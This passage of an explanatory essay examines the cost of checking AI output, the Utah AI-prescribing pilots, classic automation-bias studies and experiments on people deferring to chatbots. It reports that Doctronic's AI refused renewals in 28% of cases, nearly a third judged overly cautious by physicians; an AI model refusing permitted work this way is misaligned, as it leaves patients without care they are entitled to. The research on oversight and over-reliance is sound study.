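More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second, which falls only if experts become more experienced or cheaper, or if mistakes show up sooner. A mistake can take milliseconds to show up, as when a program fails to compile, or years, as with an investment in a start-up. If this delay doubles, the checker needs twice the experience to keep the second cost the same.

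A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result if that costs less than its checking budget. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| | The firm can afford to check | The firm cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

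The program that sorts holiday photographs belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, at least for the sorting itself. The shop owner's contract is probably in the Runaway Risk Zone, because the draft is free and a lawyer's review may cost more than she is willing to pay.

Catalini and colleagues define the "Measurability Gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can understate the danger. Suppose AI is cheaper for 60 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks, yet AI does 30 that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the unchecked tasks drive the risk. They use the gap as a gauge because it converges with the share of unchecked tasks as AI becomes cheaper than people at everything.

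The formula for the cost of checking is the weakest part of the model. A lawyer takes about as long to look for missing carve-outs whether the leak would happen next month or in ten years. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker remains answerable until the outcome is known, and that experience lets an expert foresee the outcome without waiting for it. The first point applies better to an investor than to a lawyer with a list of standard clauses.

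In the model, a task can also be cheap to automate even if its mistakes are slow to appear. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that tasks without objective measures of success strongly resist automation because AI has little to learn from. If he is right, many tasks with slow feedback belong in the Pure Tacit Zone, where nobody is tempted to use AI unchecked. Contracts are a counterexample, because AI systems learned to write them fluently, largely by imitating existing text, without ever learning which ones held up in court.

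### Where future checkers come from

In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work. Junior lawyers, for example, learn what a sound contract looks like by drafting hundreds of routine ones with someone correcting them. If AI drafts these contracts instead, firms save money but train fewer people who could check its work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

In its simplest form, a profession's stock of experience grows with the time its members spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. The stock settles where the two balance:

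long-run experience = (routine work + practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss

Suppose a profession does one unit of routine work a year and loses 10% of its experience a year. Its stock of experience settles at 10. If AI takes over 60% of the routine work and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually falls to 4, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. The fall is slow, and after five years the stock is still about 7.6.

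Practice on simulated cases can make up for the lost experience, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such practice better than much of today's training. But someone has to pay for it, whereas the routine contracts juniors used to learn on paid for themselves. The equation also assumes that checking builds no skill, so a junior who reviews AI drafts all day learns nothing. That seems too pessimistic, even if workplace studies do find some loss of skill.

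The "Codifier's Curse" concerns people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI draft, she leaves a record of what was wrong and how to fix it. A developer can train the next model on that record, which could make her less necessary later. If she refused the work, another lawyer would take the fee, so experts as a group hand over knowledge that each would prefer the group to keep.

The same record can also make checking easier. If the lawyer writes down every clause a data-storage contract needs, the list helps an AI model draft the contract and helps the shop owner check it. Catalini and colleagues allow for this elsewhere, listing audited records and archives of past outcomes among the things that bring mistakes to light sooner. Codified expertise could widen or narrow the gap, depending on which effect is larger, and their economic model does not determine which is.

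### What the model assumes and what it derives

Much of the pessimism comes from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that computing power lowers the cost of production without limit but does not lower the cost of human checking, and that people do less routine work as AI does more. In the core model, they take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that AI systems drift away from what people want in proportion to the gap, and that human oversight pulls them back.

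They derive from these assumptions that AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task, and that the share of work that is both automated and checked can never exceed the share people can afford to check. Without extra practice, the long-run stock of experience and the checkable share of work both fall or at best stay level. Bigger checking budgets, more practice and faster feedback each counteract this. The short proofs show the direction of each effect but not its size, so they leave open whether the Runaway Risk Zone covers 2% of the economy or 40%.

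Catalini and colleagues left the Codifier's Curse out of their core model to keep the mathematics manageable and described it as an extension, so it is not a derived result. Their statement that the gap is "structurally destined to widen" holds only if institutions stay as they are, and they say that the bad outcome is avoidable.

### When a check is worth its cost

A much smaller model is enough for one buyer with one task. Let *p* be the chance that the output is right, *V* the value of good work and *L* the loss from accepting bad work. The buyer's check costs *c*, and has a catch rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*. She throws away whatever she flags, so flagged work is worth nothing to her. The delegated task is then worth

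*p*(1 − *f*)*V* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

The first term represents the good work she keeps, and the second represents the bad work that gets past her. *V* and *L* come from what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate measure her skill at checking.

Suppose a sound contract is worth 100 to the shop owner, a faulty one costs her 1,000, a check costs 10, and she never rejects a sound draft.

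| Chance the draft is right | Catch rate | Worth without a check | Worth with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | −10 | 60 |
| 90% | 10% | −10 | −10 |
| 99% | 80% | 89 | 87 |

In the first row, whether the owner should delegate depends on skill at checking. Without a check, she would do better to keep the records on her own computer, which costs her nothing in this model. In the second row, the check costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 10, so she gains nothing by checking.

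False alarms make a poor checker worse than no checker. This shows up with these payoffs if the baker and the printer throw away flagged drafts instead of sending them to a lawyer. The baker, who catches 10% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, then averages −19 per contract. The printer, who catches 60% and wrongly flags about 4%, averages 36.

The last row shows a rational route to unchecked use. The owner is a good checker, but the draft is so likely to be right that her effort no longer pays. In general, checking pays when

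(1 − *p*)*dL* > *pfV* + *c*

For a checker who catches 80% of faults and raises no false alarms, the cut-off is an error rate of 1.25%. If the rate is lower, she should accept every draft unread, even though about one in a hundred will contain a fault that harms her. Accepting each of those faulty drafts is a case of over-reliance, although her policy was sensible. Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result, finding that people delegate decisions they could have improved.

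Better AI does not always lead to less checking, because people may give a better system more important work. If the loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the check in the last row prevents an expected loss of 80, well above its cost of 10.

An employer also has to motivate the person who checks. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into gathering information when an AI system frequently makes the decision. An organisation that needs their effort may do best to leave the final decision with them, even if the AI predicts better. It may even choose not to make the AI more reliable.

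### What checking a sample buys

The formula requires *p*, which the shop owner does not know. Someone with many outputs can estimate it by checking a random sample.

Suppose a checker examines *n* outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the usual upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. After 100 clean cases the error rate is probably no higher than 3%, and after 500 no higher than 0.6%. One error among 100 cases raises the bound to about 4.7%.

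This assumes a checker who never misses anything. With a catch rate of *d* the bound becomes 3/(*nd*).

| Clean cases | Perfect checker | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.75% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.75% | 2% |

The last column is realistic for some experts, such as the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. If such a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 100 cases, as many as one in ten may still be faulty.

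The owner would also have to check many cases before she could justify using a system's output unread. Her cut-off was an error rate of 1.25%, and with a catch rate of 80% she would need 300 cases in a row with no detected error to show that a system is below it. A system with a true error rate of 1%, which is good enough to use unread, would pass this test only about 9% of the time. A supplier that sells 100,000 contracts could easily afford the 3,000 that the checks cost, but the expense would be absurd for someone who needs only one. The result also holds only while the system and the mix of cases stay the same.

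### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has allowed a company called Nolla Health to let an AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne, with physician checks that loosen in stages. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

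The early checks can prevent harm because a physician reads the prescription before it goes out. A review the next day can only cut the harm short, and a weekly sample does nothing directly for patients outside it. These later reviews mainly measure how often the system is wrong. Relying on them is defensible because the pilot also keeps *L* small by excluding severe acne and oral drugs and by limiting the system to treatments approved in advance.

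If the physicians found no errors, and missed none, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% after the first stage and 0.6% after the second. They will probably find some. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. Four disagreements in 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 9%.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that disagreement is not the same as error. In it, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians were to review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At the launch in January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a company figure of more than 99% agreement with doctors.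 Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the request was unnecessary. Agreement with the AI system rose to 97% when either physician's approval counted. About two-thirds of the apparent AI errors may therefore have been false alarms by the first physician, or the second physician may have been too lenient. The AI system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals, or about 9% of all requests, were overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent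 review.

### Machines and insurers in place of inspectors

If a machine can do the checking, human time may stop being the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues partly avoid this objection by how they define "verification". They count a check as production once it has been turned into a test that a computer can run, and only the remaining checks as verification. Checking by people therefore stays scarce under their definition, but it could shrink to very few checks.

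They also consider using AI systems to check other AI systems, and grant that the cost of doing so would fall towards zero as computing power grows. But they argue that a checker built like the drafter will miss the same faults, giving firms a false sense of security. They model this as a penalty that they assume is large, but experiments are needed to measure its actual size.

The decision formula suggests that even a mediocre automatic check can be worth having. If a machine catches half of the faults, raises no false alarms and costs 0.1, the draft that is right 99% of the time is worth 93.9, compared with 89 unchecked and 87 with the careful human reader. If the machine also rejects 5% of sound drafts, its advantage over not checking disappears, unless the owner can replace a rejected draft at no cost, as she often can with AI.

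Another objection is that buyers do not need to inspect work if somebody else will pay when it fails. If the supplier covers the whole loss, *L* is zero for the shop owner and she has no reason to check. But the supplier now bears the loss, so it has a reason to check, and it can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

Liability can therefore increase checking. Suppose a faulty output costs 1,000, of which the firm bears 100 and its customers bear the rest. If drafts are right 90% of the time and a checker catches 80% of faults, the firm gets 80 on average without a check and 78 with one, so it skips the check. If it bore the whole loss, it would get −10 without a check and 60 with one. Catalini and colleagues describe unchecked output as a "Trojan Horse" externality, a hidden cost that falls on other people, and treat liability and insurance as ways to raise the budget for checking.

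Utah uses both liability and inspection. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the company's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. An acne patient who gets the wrong cream will probably notice, but liability is a weaker substitute for inspection when a fault goes unnoticed for years. An insurer would also have little history on which to base a price.

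### Evidence from hiring

If the ability to check is becoming scarcer, employers should be paying more for experienced reviewers relative to people who produce drafts. The hiring evidence that Catalini and colleagues cite only weakly supports this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms. Employment fell mainly where people mostly used AI to replace work, and held steady or grew where they used it to assist. Catalini and colleagues call this direct evidence of the Missing Junior Loop. They also cite Hui and colleagues, who found less demand for freelance writing and coding.

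Both findings are consistent with drafting losing value, but they don't show that judging drafts is gaining value, since a firm might hire fewer juniors because it needs fewer people. The fall in junior employment is at most the first step of the loop. In the example above, a profession that stopped giving juniors most of its routine work would still have about three-quarters of its experience five years later, so a shortage of checkers might not show up in wages yet even if the theory is right.

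## Simulator and cockpit studies of trust in automation

Factory and aircraft operators faced the loss of routine practice long before junior lawyers did. By the early 1980s, automatic controllers ran many industrial plants in normal conditions, and people supervised the controllers. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this made the supervisor's job harder.

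### What automation leaves to the operator

According to Bainbridge, designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and unusual skill is needed. That operator will also know less about the plant's current state than operators who ran plants by hand, who would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants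 were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills, which is the Missing Junior Loop without its economic part.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions.

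Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She also wanted computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this made them less efficient. She wanted them to "fail obviously", because a good automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can bring the process back under control. The most reliable systems may need the most expensive training, because their operators get the least practice.

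Bainbridge's short paper contains no experiment. In an earlier experiment, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. More than three decades after Bainbridge's paper, Strauch judged in *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that reuses her title, that the problems she described remained unsolved.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

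John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators decide when to use automation. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of the plant's three subsystems manually or automatically, and could switch at any time. The experimenters made one subsystem fail occasionally, and asked participants how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were that they could do the work by hand.

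Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials. People tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning accounted for 61 to 87% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. Some of that fit may reflect habit, since models of this type also use past behaviour to predict later behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely changed a setting within a session, even after a failure.

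People can have well-calibrated trust in a machine and still misuse it because they misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation was based on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Dzindolet and colleagues found both over-reliance and under-reliance in a simpler task. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, they saw a computer program's verdict before answering. They erred 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% when it was right. In other experiments, they saw the verdict only after answering. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the program's on ten random slides.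 Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the shift from over-reliance to under-reliance to the order in which people saw the advice. Order may not be the whole explanation, because the students were judging slides in one case and betting on past accuracy in the other.

### How trust forms and why it can stop changing

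Lee and See drew on such experiments and on research about trust between people to explain how trust in automation forms. They describe three kinds of information that can support trust. *Performance* is what the system does and has done, such as how reliably a controller keeps the juice at the right temperature. *Process* is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. An operator on her first day hasn't seen the controller perform, but she may already trust it because the manual explains its purpose.

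People can turn this information into trust in three ways. *Analytic* judgement means reasoning about the evidence, for example by estimating a failure rate. *Analogical* judgement relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when people trust an engineer they have never met because of how the profession trains and regulates its members. Gossip works this way too. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but rumours of a lower false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. *Affective* judgement is the feeling that follows when a system meets or violates expectations. Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than the reverse. This may help explain why a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant error, which operators could learn to work around.

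Trust also affects what people can learn about automation. An operator can observe an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump. If she distrusts it and takes over, she gets no new evidence about it, and her distrust can outlast the fault that caused it. Lee and Moray found that trust did not fully recover after reliability improved, and Lee and See suggest this lack of evidence as one reason. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with one using the automation for everything and the other for nothing. This effect is weaker for a system that only gives information, since a person can ignore its advice and still compare it with what happens.

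Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that when operators trusted automation, they used it more and monitored it less. Operators who trust automation too much may therefore miss the faults that ought to lower their trust.

### Missed failures and false prompts

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how an automated system's consistency affects the person monitoring it. In two experiments with a flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

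After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation of variable reliability. Both groups detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but monitored badly when they also had to fly. This qualifies Bainbridge's point about attention, although each session lasted only 30 minutes. Lee and See report that later experiments found the same poor monitoring with experienced pilots and with rarer failures. In another experiment, people who took back the monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes were much better at detecting failures afterwards, which supports Bainbridge's case for regular manual control.

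*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of what appears to be the same experiment. In the experiment, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that displayed a prompt when they needed to act. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

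The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It displayed nothing at six events, which gave students the chance to make an *omission error*, failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not announce it. It gave a false prompt at another six, which allowed a *commission error*, following the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

| Events | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
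|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 at which the aid displayed nothing | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 at which the aid gave a false prompt | 3.9 false prompts followed (65%) | No prompt to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The students gained about eleven correct responses by using the aid and lost about six, so they did better with it overall. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. The total counts each event equally, but in a real aircraft one false prompt could matter more than eleven missed gauge readings.

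The students who had the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet most still followed most of its false prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for evidence oneself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an account of it as a mental shortcut from an account of it as too much trust. These results fit the shortcut account better, because a person can let an aid replace their own search without rating it highly.

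In a follow-up experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" added to each prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Students whose training explained both kinds of error made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events.

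Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes remembered expected cues that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The link may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

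### Whether complacency is a fault

MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) quotes a definition of complacency that refers to an "unjustified assumption" that a system is in a satisfactory state. Moray objected to this kind of judgement. Someone with several tasks and a reliable machine should check the machine only occasionally, because each check takes attention from the other tasks. Even with the best possible schedule, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. An experimenter therefore cannot treat a missed failure as evidence that she checked too rarely without knowing how often an ideal monitor would have checked. The shop owner who accepts drafts unread because 99% of them are sound is in a similar position.

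Skitka's totals partly support this objection, because the students did better overall with the aid. If they had sensibly moved their attention elsewhere, though, some other part of their work should have improved, but they steered no more accurately than students without the aid and found the work just as hard. Dividing attention is also a poor excuse for following a false prompt, because the prompt directs the person to a particular gauge, which takes only a glance to check. Moray's objection is therefore more convincing for omission errors than for commission errors.

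Lee and See cite an experiment in which people whose questionnaire answers suggested a high potential for complacency detected more automation failures than the others did (53% against 19%). Alberdi et al. (2009) also criticise the term "over-reliance", which they think can mislead people about causes and therefore about remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. The term does not imply a particular cause if it is used only to mean accepting wrong output.

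### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), shows that the error went unnoticed for about 34 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See give.

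Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm. The map on the main console looked exactly as it had before.

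Several other checks on the ship also failed. The autopilot had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning, but both now used the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, much as Bainbridge's operators copied down numbers. A separate radio navigation system showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the officers had not carefully compared it with the GPS during the voyage. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its setting for harbours.

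As the ship neared land, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights to one side and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing about either report.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the system, the procedures for using it and the second officer's failure to act. The system had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers had good reason to trust it in general. Like the baker with the contracts, they failed to notice that this particular output was wrong, but they had evidence of the error that the baker lacked.

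### From control rooms to language models

The error rates from these studies do not carry over to language models. Skitka's students could check the automated aid's prompts against gauges that were always accurate. The shop owner has no equally reliable way to check for a missing carve-out. Operators also learned to use their systems over hours or years, whereas many people use language models without any training.

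The automation in these studies also had narrow functions, which made it easier to know what to trust. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce people's trust in a similar but independent one. A language model produces contracts, recipes and programs through the same text box, with nothing to show where its competence ends. Its purpose is too broad to indicate what it does well, and a layperson cannot follow its process. If she cannot judge its performance either, she may rely on analogy and trust a contract because it reads like one a lawyer wrote.

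The lesson about independent checks also applies to AI output. Asking a model to review a contract it drafted is like checking a ship's position with the same GPS receiver that is steering it. Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they don't practise applies too, and researchers now look for this loss among doctors and programmers. Her point about attention matters more for someone who spends all day supervising AI agents that rarely fail than for someone who reads one contract.

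People can also stop learning about a language model, as operators did with the pump. A shop owner who gave up on AI after a bad draft in 2024 hasn't seen what newer models can do. Unlike the operators, she can ask for a new draft without relying on it, but she still needs some way to tell whether it is better.

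## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer and then answers again, so researchers can see whether the advice changed the person's mind. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence like this. Four showed people the advice together with the question, and some used both designs.

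The first answer shows what the person would have done alone. Without it, an experimenter can only compare the averages of people with and without AI. But people may want to defend the first answer they gave, and hardly anyone writes down their own answer before asking a chatbot. These experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

### Measuring both mistakes

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use the first answer. One covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, so the advice could help:

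share of helpful advice adopted = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

The other covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the advice could do harm:

share of harmful advice resisted = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who rejects most of the helpful advice is under-relying on the AI, and someone who accepts most of the harmful advice is over-relying on it. The same person can do both. Suppose the printer answers 100 questions about contracts, sees an AI system's answers and then answers them again.

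| Before the advice | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the printer is right | 10 | 4 |
| Neither is right | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

She accepted 70% of the helpful advice (21 of 30) and rejected 40% of the harmful advice (4 of 10), which raised her score from 60 to 75. The AI alone would have scored 80. She would have scored 90 if she had accepted all the helpful advice and rejected all the harmful advice.

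Very little of her improvement came from her judgement. She switched to the AI's answer in 27 of the 40 cases in which only one of them was right. If she had chosen those 27 cases at random, she would have averaged 73.5 correct answers, so her ability to tell good advice from bad gained her 1.5 correct answers. To beat the AI, she needed to reject more pieces of harmful advice than helpful advice, but she rejected 4 harmful pieces and 9 helpful ones.

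In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than the person alone where the person was stronger. The experiments mostly used AI systems much weaker than current ones, so AI now outperforms people on more tasks than it did then.

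### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, researchers argued about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite the best-known finding on each side. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency they called "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that, in structured tasks, people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, which they called "algorithm appreciation".

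These findings are compatible, because the participants knew different things and had different alternatives to the algorithm. People who have just watched an algorithm fail have a reason to avoid it that others lack, though they may give that failure too much weight. A person can also prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own opinion to both, as Dzindolet's students did when they bet cafeteria coupons on their own answers. People discount human advisers too. A review cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

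### Following a chatbot into a tempting mistake

Recent experiments with chatbots have found much more deference than that. Shaw and Nave used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invite a quick wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

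An online survey included a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants could ask it as much or as little as they liked and could enter any answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory attempted seven puzzles each. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. The chatbot was right on about half the puzzles, so its users averaged about 51%, slightly better than people working alone. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot.

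Reports of this research give two figures for how often people accepted wrong answers, 80% and 73%. The paper reports both, 79.8% for the first experiment alone and 73.2% for all three experiments combined. The combined figure is lower largely because half the participants in the third experiment were given financial incentives and feedback to make them careful, and they accepted only 58% of the wrong answers.

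Both percentages exclude the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, but doesn't mention this exclusion. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles for which it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles (53% of 80%).

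The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better estimate of the harm from the bad advice than even the 42% figure, which is too high. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people already tend to give to the puzzle, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, so it's impossible to tell from their data which individuals gave up a right one.

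Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", and they distinguish it from sensibly handing a subtask to a tool. They classified a case as surrender whenever a person consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. But a person who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would also be counted as surrendering, and the explanations supported answers that people find convincing anyway.

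The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse both with and without the chatbot. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether pay and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct response, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

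| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% right | 64.2% right |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% right | 81.0% right |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% right | 45.5% right |

Yet wrong advice from the chatbot hurt the careful group more. Compared with working alone, it lowered accuracy by about 19 points in that group and by about 12 points among people who got no pay or feedback. The drop was larger in the careful group because people who tried harder were more accurate on their own. These baselines are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Everyone in the careful group got both pay and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

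### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one, as the shop owner does when she decides not to proceed. Most experiments on AI advice leave out this option, but Marcoccia and colleagues made it the main subject of five experiments with 3,132 participants.

The researchers wanted questions that AI would get wrong, so they asked about small visual details in films. Two of the six questions were about the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so a language model trained mainly on online text is likely to invent an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models often answered the other questions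 correctly, but all three failed on Monica's vehicle.

Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The table shows the share of questions they declined to answer in each of the five experiments. The widely reported fall from 44% to 3% comes from the second experiment, which had the highest baseline.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
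|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence rating after each answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment reminder at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown unasked | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

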